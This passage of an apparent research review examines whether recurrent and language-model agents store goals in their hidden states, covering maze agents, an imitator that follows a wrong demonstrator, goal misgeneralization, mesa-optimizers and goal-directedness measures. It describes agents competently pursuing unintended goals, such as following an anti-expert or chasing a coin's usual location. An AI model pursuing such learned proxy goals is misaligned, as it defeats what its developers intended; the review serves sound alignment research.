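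Li and colleagues assume that updates shrink distances like this only within a limited region around a loop. If the shrinking happened everywhere, two agents that received the same observations for long enough would end up in the same state, and the network would lose whatever each had found out earlier. One of their experiments suggests that there are many such regions. They started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it one repeating sequence of observations, and it settled into many different loops. Most of the loops produced actions that did not fit the observations, so an agent in the real maze would have left them, but a few clusters produced the right actions throughout. The same observations can therefore sustain different hidden states, which the network needs in order to remember something out of sight.

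The loops also survive disturbances. When the researchers added random noise to the hidden state of a settled agent, the state usually returned to its loop quickly, both in mazes and in most of the games. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or other fish move independently and the agent rarely sees the same sequence twice. This suggests that the network relies partly on familiar observations to keep the memory stable.

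### Similar paths have similar loops

The researchers next asked how the loops relate to the paths the agents walk. They turned each path into a picture that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it, and they averaged the hidden states in each loop. They then applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sum of hidden units and the weighted sum of pixels that correlate most strongly across many examples. It then finds a second pair that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on.

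In trained networks, each of the first ten pairs had a correlation above 0.7. The distance between two loops also correlated with the distance between the corresponding paths, at 0.95 in one set of maze agents and at 0.85 and 0.75 in two sets of agents that played Jumper. Paths of similar length and direction had loops that lay close together.

Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden state preserves how behaviours relate to one another, but their analysis does not separate the shape of a route from its destination. The length and direction of a path roughly determine where it ends. If the hidden state stored only the goal's position relative to the start, agents with neighbouring goals would have similar states and would usually walk similar paths, so at least the first few correlations would probably be high. Later correlations might reflect the shape of the route in more detail.

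### What the transplant carries over

In the transplant experiment, which used the maze agents trained by evolution strategies, an agent given the hidden state of one that had already settled in the same maze took about 50 steps to settle instead of about 250. To find which dimensions produced this head start, Li and colleagues converted the state into its CCA coordinates before the transplant, replaced some of them with random numbers and converted the result back. The head start survived when they kept only the path-related dimensions and disappeared when they randomized only those. With those dimensions randomized, the agent did about as well as one with a blank state, so it had lost the head start but could still explore. The survival of the head start when only those dimensions were kept also rules out the possibility that they merely accompany the information the agent uses.

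The researchers do not report a control in which they randomize other dimensions that vary as much as the path-related ones. Before applying CCA, they reduced the hidden states to their principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and the path-related dimensions may account for much of that variation. Without the control, we cannot tell how much the result depends on the match with the paths and how much on preserving or destroying a large part of the state.

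The greater difficulty is still interpreting what the second agent received. Both agents had the same start, goal and walls, so the second agent could have skipped its search if it had received a goal location, a route, a map or a set of local habits. The researchers selected the dimensions by comparing them with whole paths, so a route is the most natural interpretation. But the previous comparison showed that a goal location could produce a similar match.

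In the earlier experiments, the return journey in the houses made it implausible that the agents remembered a list of moves, and the random starts in the 4×4 maze ruled it out. Random starts would be harder to interpret here, because an agent with a 3×3 window and no coordinates would first have to work out where it was, and it might fail at that even if it remembered the goal's location.

A cleaner test would be to transplant the settled state and then close a passage on the usual path. An agent that had only a route would have to search again from the obstruction. An agent with a goal location should favour openings in the right direction, and one with a map should take a detour that the original agent had already explored. These three cases could be hard to tell apart in a single maze, but their search times would differ over many mazes.

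Transplanting the hidden state from one maze to another would show whether the state can redirect the agent. If the goal was in the north-east of the first maze and is in the south-west of the second, an agent that carries over the old location should start by heading north-east, even where the new walls force it to use different moves. Li and colleagues report no such test. In the transplant they did perform, the second agent was in a maze where it would normally have found the same goal by itself about 200 steps later. This shows that the hidden state can make the agent reach a good path sooner, but not that changing the state would send it somewhere else.

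## An agent that keeps following the wrong demonstrator

The maze agents remembered places or routes that had brought them reward, so following memory also meant seeking reward. An agent that learns a route by watching a demonstrator can remember one that loses reward. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent, trained at Google DeepMind. The preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports additional tests.

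### A hidden order and a bot that knows it

The agent moves around a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a hidden cyclic order, which it can follow in either direction. It earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and 1 for each correct sphere after that. It loses 1 point for entering a wrong sphere and then has to start the sequence again from there. The spheres' positions and order change between episodes. With n spheres, a random order is correct with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five.

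The agent senses objects, distances and the spheres' colours with a grid of LIDAR rays. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the network also receives the reward from the previous step, which indicates when a sphere was wrong.

The demonstrator is a scripted bot that knows the order. The agent earns nothing for staying close to the bot, only for its own visits to spheres. The training method is a model-free actor-critic method with four additions:

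- An LSTM with 512 units gives the agent a memory, which starts afresh in each episode.
- The bot vanishes and reappears at random, so remembering the order pays off.
- An extra training objective requires the network to predict the bot's position relative to the agent.
- An automatic schedule makes the worlds harder as the agent improves.

Agents without the LSTM, the bot or the extra objective scored about zero. Those that trained without the bot learned to avoid spheres altogether. Agents whose bot never vanished during training could follow it but could not continue alone once it left.

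The schedule depends on how much the agent gains from the bot. Let E be the bot's score, and let A be the agent's score when the bot is there for the full episode, for the first half or not at all (solo). The measure is

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that only follows the bot scores about ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75. One that also remembers scores about 1, and one that does equally well without the bot scores 0. The worlds became harder when the score exceeded 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75.

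This schedule probably matters for what went wrong later. In a small, empty world with four spheres and no schedule, an agent first learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by trying spheres itself, by which point it was outscoring the bot. So this kind of network can learn to discover the order from its rewards. The researchers deliberately kept their main agent from reaching that last stage by making the worlds hard enough that copying remained better than exploring alone.

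### What the agent remembers

In the recall tests, the demonstrator bot stayed for 900 steps and then left for good. The agent kept scoring well for several more periods of 900 steps, although its training episodes had each lasted only 1,800 steps. The researchers also ran the test with recordings of a human player as the demonstrator.

Each cycle has two correct directions, and Bhoopchand and colleagues used this to check that the agent was copying. An agent that worked out the order by itself would have no reason to prefer the demonstrated direction. In 1,000 trials, every correct lap the agent completed was in the direction the bot had demonstrated.

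The agent remembered routes less reliably than it followed the bot. The preprint reports perfect recall in flat, empty worlds with five spheres, however often the route crossed itself. With six spheres and many crossings, the agent still followed perfectly but remembered less well. When the researchers added random noise to the bot's movements, the agent could recall the route with up to about 30% noise and follow the bot even at 50%. It can evidently follow a bot without storing a usable copy of the bot's route.

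### Two kinds of neuron

Bhoopchand and colleagues also looked for single units with a clear meaning in the LSTM's output. To find *social neurons*, they recorded 200 episodes and trained a classifier to tell from the 512 units whether the bot was present. A few units received over 90% of the classifier's total learned weight. In one example that Google DeepMind (2022) published, a unit's activity averaged about 0.00 while the bot was present and about 0.15 after it left.

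The extra objective trained the network to predict where the bot was, so we would expect it to track the bot. An agent trained without that objective had no social neurons. The researchers replaced the social neurons with random values only in the data they gave to the classifier. This tests which units the classifier relies on, but not whether the agent uses the social neurons to decide when to follow.

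The other type is the *goal neuron*, where "goal" is the researchers' word for a sphere. They found one by looking for units whose activity varied conspicuously during an episode. It becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active inside it, whether or not the bot is present and whatever the reward. It therefore appears to record that the agent has reached a sphere. Nothing in the published analysis suggests that it represents which sphere comes next or whether the current one is correct.

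### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this agent as one example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though the feedback in training was correct. If the reward was faulty, the problem is instead called goal misspecification.

The video game CoinRun is a standard illustration of how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward. The agent gets a reward only for collecting a coin, which during training is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to show that an agent can learn the goal "go to the end of the level" instead. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, agents typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level and ran to the end.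 Making the coin invisible hardly changed their rewards, which suggests that they only hit it by accident. Agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level collected it wherever it was.

In the sphere experiment, Shah and colleagues paired the agent with each of three bots: the usual expert, one that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds in worlds of 32 by 32 metres with five spheres, and the bots no longer vanished. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Under the game's rules, entering ten spheres and getting all but the first wrong gives 1 − 9 = −8 points, whereas doing nothing or acting at random usually gives 0 or 1.

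The agent still navigated around obstacles competently. For comparison, Shah and colleagues flipped its observations upside down, and it got stuck near one edge of the map. They do not count this failure as goal misgeneralization, because the agent had lost its skills.

The agent could have avoided most of its losses by staying away from the spheres, which does not require knowing the order. It is less clear whether the agent was *capable* of the intended task in the new situation, as the definition that Shah and colleagues use requires, because it cannot find the order without a bot. They count an agent as capable if a little further training would make it good at the task. They report no such training for this agent, but the agent in the small world makes it plausible that more training would work.

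Under their definition, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not the agent represents that goal internally. Mesa-optimizers, which do represent an objective, are a special case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) focuses more on what is inside the network. It uses the term "internally-represented goals" for learned reward models and any other learned representations that play a similar role. The anti-expert result shows that the agent behaves as if its goal were to imitate, but not whether this goal is represented anywhere in the hidden state.

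### A stored route or a habit of following

The hidden state might hold the wrong route as the agent's current objective, which it then pursues despite the penalties. Alternatively, the weights might contain a fixed disposition to follow any bot in sight, in which case the agent would need no stored objective at all. The experiments by both groups bear on this:

| What the bot does | What the agent does | Does this require a stored route? |
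|---|---|---|
| Never appears | Fails to find the order | No |
| Shows a correct route, then leaves | Repeats it | Yes |
| Shows a wrong route, then leaves | Repeats it | Yes |
| Shows a correct route, then a wrong one | Follows it onto the wrong one | No |
| Stays and is always wrong | Follows it | No |

In the anti-expert experiment, the bot was always present, so a disposition in the weights is enough to explain the result. The agent may also have had little memory to rely on. Its training worlds were all smaller than 32 by 32 metres, and its recall got worse in larger worlds.

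The case where the bot changes its route is stronger evidence for a disposition to follow the bot. For 900 steps the bot led the agent around a cycle that the agent's rewards confirmed was correct. If the stored route had been controlling the agent's behavior, the agent should have stayed on that route when the bot left it, but it followed the bot. Either a visible bot takes precedence over the memory, or watching the bot replaces the memory very quickly.

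But a disposition to follow cannot explain why the agent repeats a wrong route after the bot has left. There is then nobody to follow, and the route is new in each episode, so the agent must be getting it from the hidden state. Bhoopchand and colleagues reported this test, which separates the two explanations, in their preprint some months before the work of Shah and colleagues appeared, and again in the 2023 article. But both versions show the path from a single episode, so we do not know how often the agent repeats a wrong route or for how long.

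Both explanations are therefore partly right. The hidden state can hold a particular wrong route, but the tendency to copy bots and rely on what they show comes from the weights.

That trust may even be a reasonable inference from the agent's training. Suppose a share ε of the bots in training had always been wrong, and that an agent following a reliable bot still gets a penalty at a fraction q of spheres through its own slips. After k penalties in a row, the odds that the bot is wrong would be

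ε/(1 − ε) · (1/q)ᵏ

If we invent values of ε = 0.001 and q = 0.05, three penalties make the bot about eight times as likely to be wrong as reliable. If ε is 0, the odds that it is wrong stay at zero after any number of penalties. The real agent had met only near-perfect bots, so it had no chance to learn in training that a penalty is evidence against the bot. Its trust in the bot must be in the weights, like the bandit learners' assumption that the arms are linked. Both groups suggest training with a wider range of demonstrators, including bad ones. The CoinRun result makes this remedy plausible, but neither group reports trying it on the sphere agent.

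### Tests that would separate them further

A small change to the removal test would show whether the agent still remembers a correct route after the bot switches to a wrong one. The bot would demonstrate the correct route, follow a wrong one for a lap and then leave. If the agent returned to the correct route, its memory of that route would have survived while it followed the bot. If it repeated the wrong route, the new demonstration would have overwritten the old one.

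Editing the memory would be more direct. One could run the agent twice in the same world, with bots that show different routes, and swap the two hidden states just after the bots leave. If the hidden state determines the route, the agent in each run should switch to the route shown in the other. If the agent is just following the bots, the same swap while they are still present should change little. Unlike the transplants between maze agents, this swap could send an agent somewhere it would not otherwise have gone.

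One could also edit the social neurons, setting them to the values they normally have when no bot is around while the agent follows a bot that has gone wrong. If these neurons control the choice between following and remembering, the agent should ignore the bot and fall back on its stored route. Comparing all the units between laps with a reliable bot and laps with the anti-expert could show whether the penalties leave any trace in the hidden state. If they do, the hidden state contains information that something is wrong, but the agent does not act on it. Neither group reports any of these edits or comparisons.

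It is also unclear what the agent stores when it remembers a route. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a path through the world or the order in which to visit the spheres. They propose moving the spheres when the bot leaves, without changing their order. An agent that had stored a path would walk to where the spheres used to be, while one that had stored the order would visit the spheres in their new places, by a route that no bot had shown it.

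## Which of these agents holds a goal

If researchers swapped the hidden states of two agents and each then walked to the other's destination, the researchers might have swapped the agents' goals, or only their beliefs about where to find reward. To choose between these descriptions, one first has to decide what something in a hidden state would have to do to count as a goal.

### Five tests

If part of the hidden state represents a goal, meaning an outcome that stays the same when the plan for reaching it changes, it should pass five tests:

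- *Readable:* a simple probe recovers the outcome from the hidden state better than from the observation or from an untrained network.
- *Steering:* changing that part of the state changes which outcome the agent works towards, and not merely its route.
- *Lasting:* the representation remains when the observation no longer shows the outcome.
- *Stable:* it survives noise in the hidden state or a disturbance in the environment.
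- *Served by plans:* if something blocks the agent's way, the agent finds another way to the same outcome.

A record of the past can be readable, lasting and stable without affecting what the agent does. Editing a stored list of moves can send the agent somewhere else, but the list fails as soon as a wall blocks the way. So a candidate has to pass all the tests to count as a goal. "Not tested" in the table means the researchers report no such experiment.

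| Agent and candidate goal | Readable | Steering | Lasting | Stable | Served by plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban: planned pushes | Yes | Route only | Board always in view | Reverts to efficient plans | These are the plan |
| Sokoban: next target | Weakly | Rarely | Targets always in view | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dota 2: building to attack | Yes, but no observation baseline | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
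| ForageWorld: next food patch | Future position only | Not tested | Probably, from behaviour | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mazes with doors: goal square | Not tested | Not tested | Goal always in view | Not tested | Yes, for the visible goal |
| Bandits: best arm | Yes, but also in untrained networks | Partly | Yes | Not tested | No routes to revise |
| Houses: goal's coordinates | Not tested | Not tested | Given at every step | Not tested | Yes, for the given goal |
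| Maze with rollouts: goal's location | Yes, after training for it | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | Yes, from random starts |
| Maze with 3×3 window: goal or route | Partly, as the shape of a path | Head start only | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Imitator: demonstrated route | Not tested | Not tested by editing | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

No candidate passes every test, mostly because nobody has run the experiments. The largest gaps are in steering, the most important test. Researchers have moved boxes onto other routes and shortened an agent's search, but only in the bandit experiments did they write a different "best" option into the hidden state and observe the agent's choices. Those choices often did not match the implanted belief. Only the agent with the 3×3 window has a firm result for stability. Li and colleagues disturbed both the environment's state and the agent's hidden state,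 and the loop of hidden states recovered from both.

### A carried plan for visible targets

The Sokoban agent carries a plan in its hidden state from step to step, but its goal does not depend on that state. When Guez and colleagues reset the hidden state of a small DRC at every step, the agent still solved most of the easy levels, so its goal must have come from its weights and its view of the board.

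The agent's replanning supports the view that it treats its stored route as a means to a goal. After Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing it along a roundabout route, it usually switched to a shorter one. An agent that valued the stored route for its own sake would have stayed on it.

The probe and edits for the next target worked so badly that the network may have no separate label for it. The next target would then be only the square where a chain of planned pushes ends, and changing it would require changing the whole chain. Since it could not stay the same while the plan changed, the definition above would make it part of the plan rather than a temporary goal, even if the agent worked for many steps to fill it.

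### Beliefs about where the reward is

In the bandits and in the mazes with a hidden goal, the state determines which outcome the agent currently seeks. Two agents with identical weights will choose differently if one's state favours the left arm and the other's favours the right. But the five tests cannot distinguish a goal of pulling the left arm from a belief that the left arm gives the most reward, because either could be read from the state, would persist and would guide the agent's actions.

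What separates them is how they respond to evidence. Suppose someone implants the belief that the left arm has won eight times and lost twice, although in truth it never pays, and that the agent has never tried the right arm. Under the Beta calculation for bandits, the estimate for the left arm starts at 9/12 = 0.75. After n straight losses it is

9/(12 + n)

which falls below the 0.5 for the untried arm when n reaches 7. An ideal player therefore switches within seven losses, and probably sooner, because trying the right arm also brings information. An agent whose goal was to pull the left arm would carry on losing.

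RL² training rewards the switch, so one would expect a bandit learner to make it. By this criterion, its hidden state holds a belief, and its weights hold the tendency to act on that belief to get reward. The same is probably true of the maze agents. Jensen and colleagues did not try implanting a false goal location in their agent, but if they had, it would presumably have walked there, found nothing and started searching again.

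The imitator kept following a wrong demonstrator through repeated penalties. Even if it persisted in the same way with a stored route, that would not prove that the route is a goal, because the imitator's training gave it no reason to stop believing what demonstrators show.

### A goal divided between weights and state

Someone could reply that it is a mistake to look for the goal in one place. Let V be whatever ranks outcomes for the agent. In Bakker's corridor it could be

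V(arm; θ, h) = 1 if the arm is the one stored in h, and 0 otherwise

The weights θ encode the rule "prefer the stored arm", and the hidden state h stores which arm that is. Ranking north against south requires both. If a goal is whatever ranks the outcomes, then the weights and the hidden state each hold part of it.

This description seems right, and it makes the question more practical. Editing h would redirect the agent for one episode, while changing the rule in θ would alter what it does in every episode. Someone who could read h would know where the agent is heading in the current episode, but not what it would do in a maze with two goals, or with a goal that no longer gave reward, because that depends on the rule. The rule in the weights is therefore more important for predicting behaviour in new situations, which is the main worry about goal misgeneralization.

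By the same reasoning, the Sokoban agent's objective is split between its weights, which encode something like "boxes belong on targets", and its observation of the board, which shows where the targets are. The hidden state holds only the plan for getting the boxes there.

### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines goals in terms of the algorithm that a network runs. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer, called the *base optimizer*, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the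 objective it uses in its search is its *mesa-objective*. The term "mesa-optimizer" does not imply a separate agent inside the network.

Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does no searching. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one of the alternatives.

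The definition matters for safety because programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Training cannot distinguish the objective "reach doors" from "reach red things". If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent with the second objective will competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

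The definition of a mesa-optimizer requires the system to represent its objective, and the system includes the weights. A network could therefore be a mesa-optimizer without holding any goal in its hidden state. Any claim that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer would have to place the objective in its weights.

Bandit learners are another possible case. Hubinger and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues among the evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. An RL² agent improves its choices within a trial, but it might do so by updating a few counts and applying a fixed rule to them. It is unclear whether this involves a search over options. Comparisons with ideal players do not settle the question, because they show a match in beliefs and choices but not in the procedure that connects them.

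### Is the Sokoban agent one?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and gives the DRC as the example. Earlier researchers had argued that transformers carry out a form of linear regression internally, but that is not the behaviour of an agent. The paper matches parts of the DRC network to each of four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what actions do, a heuristic for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing between plans.

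The way the network extends, abandons and chooses between routes supports this. The researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starts, so the mechanism is not unique to one training run, although the competition was not equally clear in all of them. In the original network, the pattern of competition had formed by about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total, so it is evidently useful early in training.

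The objective is harder to establish. The researchers propose path activity as a candidate. It lacks the training reward's step penalty, a difference they describe as benign. If path activity is an objective, it would be a mesa-objective that differs slightly and harmlessly from the base objective.

But the missing penalty may instead mean that path activity only tracks how close a route is to being complete and does not represent an objective. When the researchers got the agent to choose the longer of two half-built routes, the cause could have been a different objective or a limited search. A planner with the right objective would make the same choice if it accepted the first complete route it found.

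The analysis is also incomplete for choices that would show a preference between outcomes, such as which box to work on. Some doubts about search remain too. Two routes can compete in the hidden state, but the abstract still calls the algorithm "planning-like".

The claim therefore seems well supported for planning but too strong for the objective. Editing the network's weights would test it more decisively. Encoder kernels start chains of planned pushes at the targets, and a researcher could change those kernels so that chains started at another kind of marked square. If the agent then planned routes that brought boxes to those squares, the change would have isolated a part of the network that specifies the objective. The paper reports no such edit.

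Whether the network's procedure counts as search may matter less than it seems. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. The Sokoban agent does pursue the same outcome on larger boards and with more boxes than in training. But nobody has reported an equivalent of the red doors, a level where getting boxes onto targets no longer coincides with something that always accompanied it in training.

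### Measuring goal-directedness from outside

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of the system's behaviour. Anything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Such descriptions are true but useless, so a measure based on behaviour needs some way to discount these cases.

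MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build one on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of an agent's choices. One assumes that the agent is trying, with some level of competence, to increase a utility function U. The other is a uniform guess. For a single decision d among n options in situation s, the first prediction is

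π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s])

where β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. The measure is the improvement over guessing at the best-fitting β:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes to it 80% of the time. U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so would one that always avoided it, since β can be negative. Doubling U doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome that the agent cannot affect.

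The result depends heavily on which variables U may refer to. MacDermott and colleagues remark that for an agent that takes instructions, U has to include the instruction, or much of the agent's goal-directedness will not show up. A goal stored in a hidden state is much like an instruction in this respect. Here is what MEG gives for a perfect agent at the junction in Bakker's corridor, in normal episodes and in episodes where someone has replaced its stored bit with a random one:

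| What U may depend on | Normal episodes | Random stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| Arm reached | 0 | 0 |
| Arm reached and true location of the goal | 0.69 | 0 |
| Arm reached and stored bit | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The agent seems to have no goal if we look only at which arm it chooses, because it goes north half the time. "Reach the goal" and "reach the stored arm" predict its behavior equally well in normal episodes, and only the intervention distinguishes them.

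MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to neural networks by letting U take hidden states as input, as in the last row. They point out that any deterministic agent looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if U may refer to them. The same problem can arise with hidden states. In the corridor, the bit determines the turn at the junction and the turn determines the arm, so a simple reflex from bit to turn would also score 0.69. A large maze would be a better test because a single stored location would have to predict different moves around different walls, which a stored list of moves could not do.

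It is also hard to separate a goal from the steps towards it using MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. This makes the measure easier to apply, because researchers don't have to observe the final outcome. But a high score for an intermediate outcome does not show whether the agent wants that outcome for its own sake.

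The best-fitting U may also differ from the one the agent was trained on. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured an optimal agent each time. Its MEG for the true reward fell, because an easier task gives less evidence of deliberate effort. Its MEG for the best utility function their algorithm could find stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, which is consistent with a utility function that rewards only those squares. They also warn that a utility function may fit behaviour in familiar situations and fail in new ones. For this reason they think understanding a network's internal algorithm could eventually do better than any measure of behaviour, though in 2024 they judged the behavioural approach more tractable.

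### Language-model agents

These findings are hard to apply to language models because the networks studied differ from them. The Sokoban network is small, plays a single game and has a place in its state for every square of the board, and the researchers acknowledge that a transformer might learn a different algorithm. They also say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are optimizing a goal internally. Li and colleagues found their loops in tasks that restart repeatedly, but they expect that in tasks without such repetition the state might settle to a fixed point or behave chaotically.

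A transformer language model has no recurrent hidden state. It works from the text in its context, including what it has written so far, so a goal can persist by remaining in that text. Researchers can still ask whether the model's activations represent the goal and drive its choices.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a grid, from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and it moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. They always showed the whole grid, partly because the language models they had tried, including frontier models of the time, did poorly when shown only part of one. That would have made it hard to tell a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness.

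A small neural network could decode the goal's position from the model's activations only roughly, with its best guess less than two squares off on average. It identified the contents of squares with up to 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on the same grids. After the model had written out its reasoning, accuracy over the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before the model reasoned, another decoder predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because an agent crossing open ground often repeats the same move.

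Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes were consistent with the map it seemed to represent. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the map decoded from its activations. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement could be chance, because on open ground two of the four directions usually lead towards any given square, so even a randomly misplaced goal would make many wrong moves look right. Consistent with this, the percentage was highest in the more open grids.

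Their steering results were weak. In preliminary experiments, they copied in activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the words of the map or at the last position before the answer. The first replacement is close to giving the model a different map and the second is close to giving it a different answer, so neither isolates a representation of the goal in between. The Sokoban agent was much easier to steer, since edits at a single square could redirect a box.

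In another of their experiments, habits from training interfered with the task, as in the imitator's case. Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing in some grids. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress this in favour of the goal in its instructions. If so, what the model pursues is again divided between the goal in its prompt and attractions encoded in its weights.

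In all these experiments, the researchers knew which goal to look for because they had placed the targets, the reward or the marked square themselves, and they trained their probes accordingly. An agent that works on open-ended tasks may pursue a goal that nobody has listed. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can be misleadingly low when an agent is strongly directed towards a variable that nobody thought to measure. Probes have the same weakness, because someone has to choose their labels.
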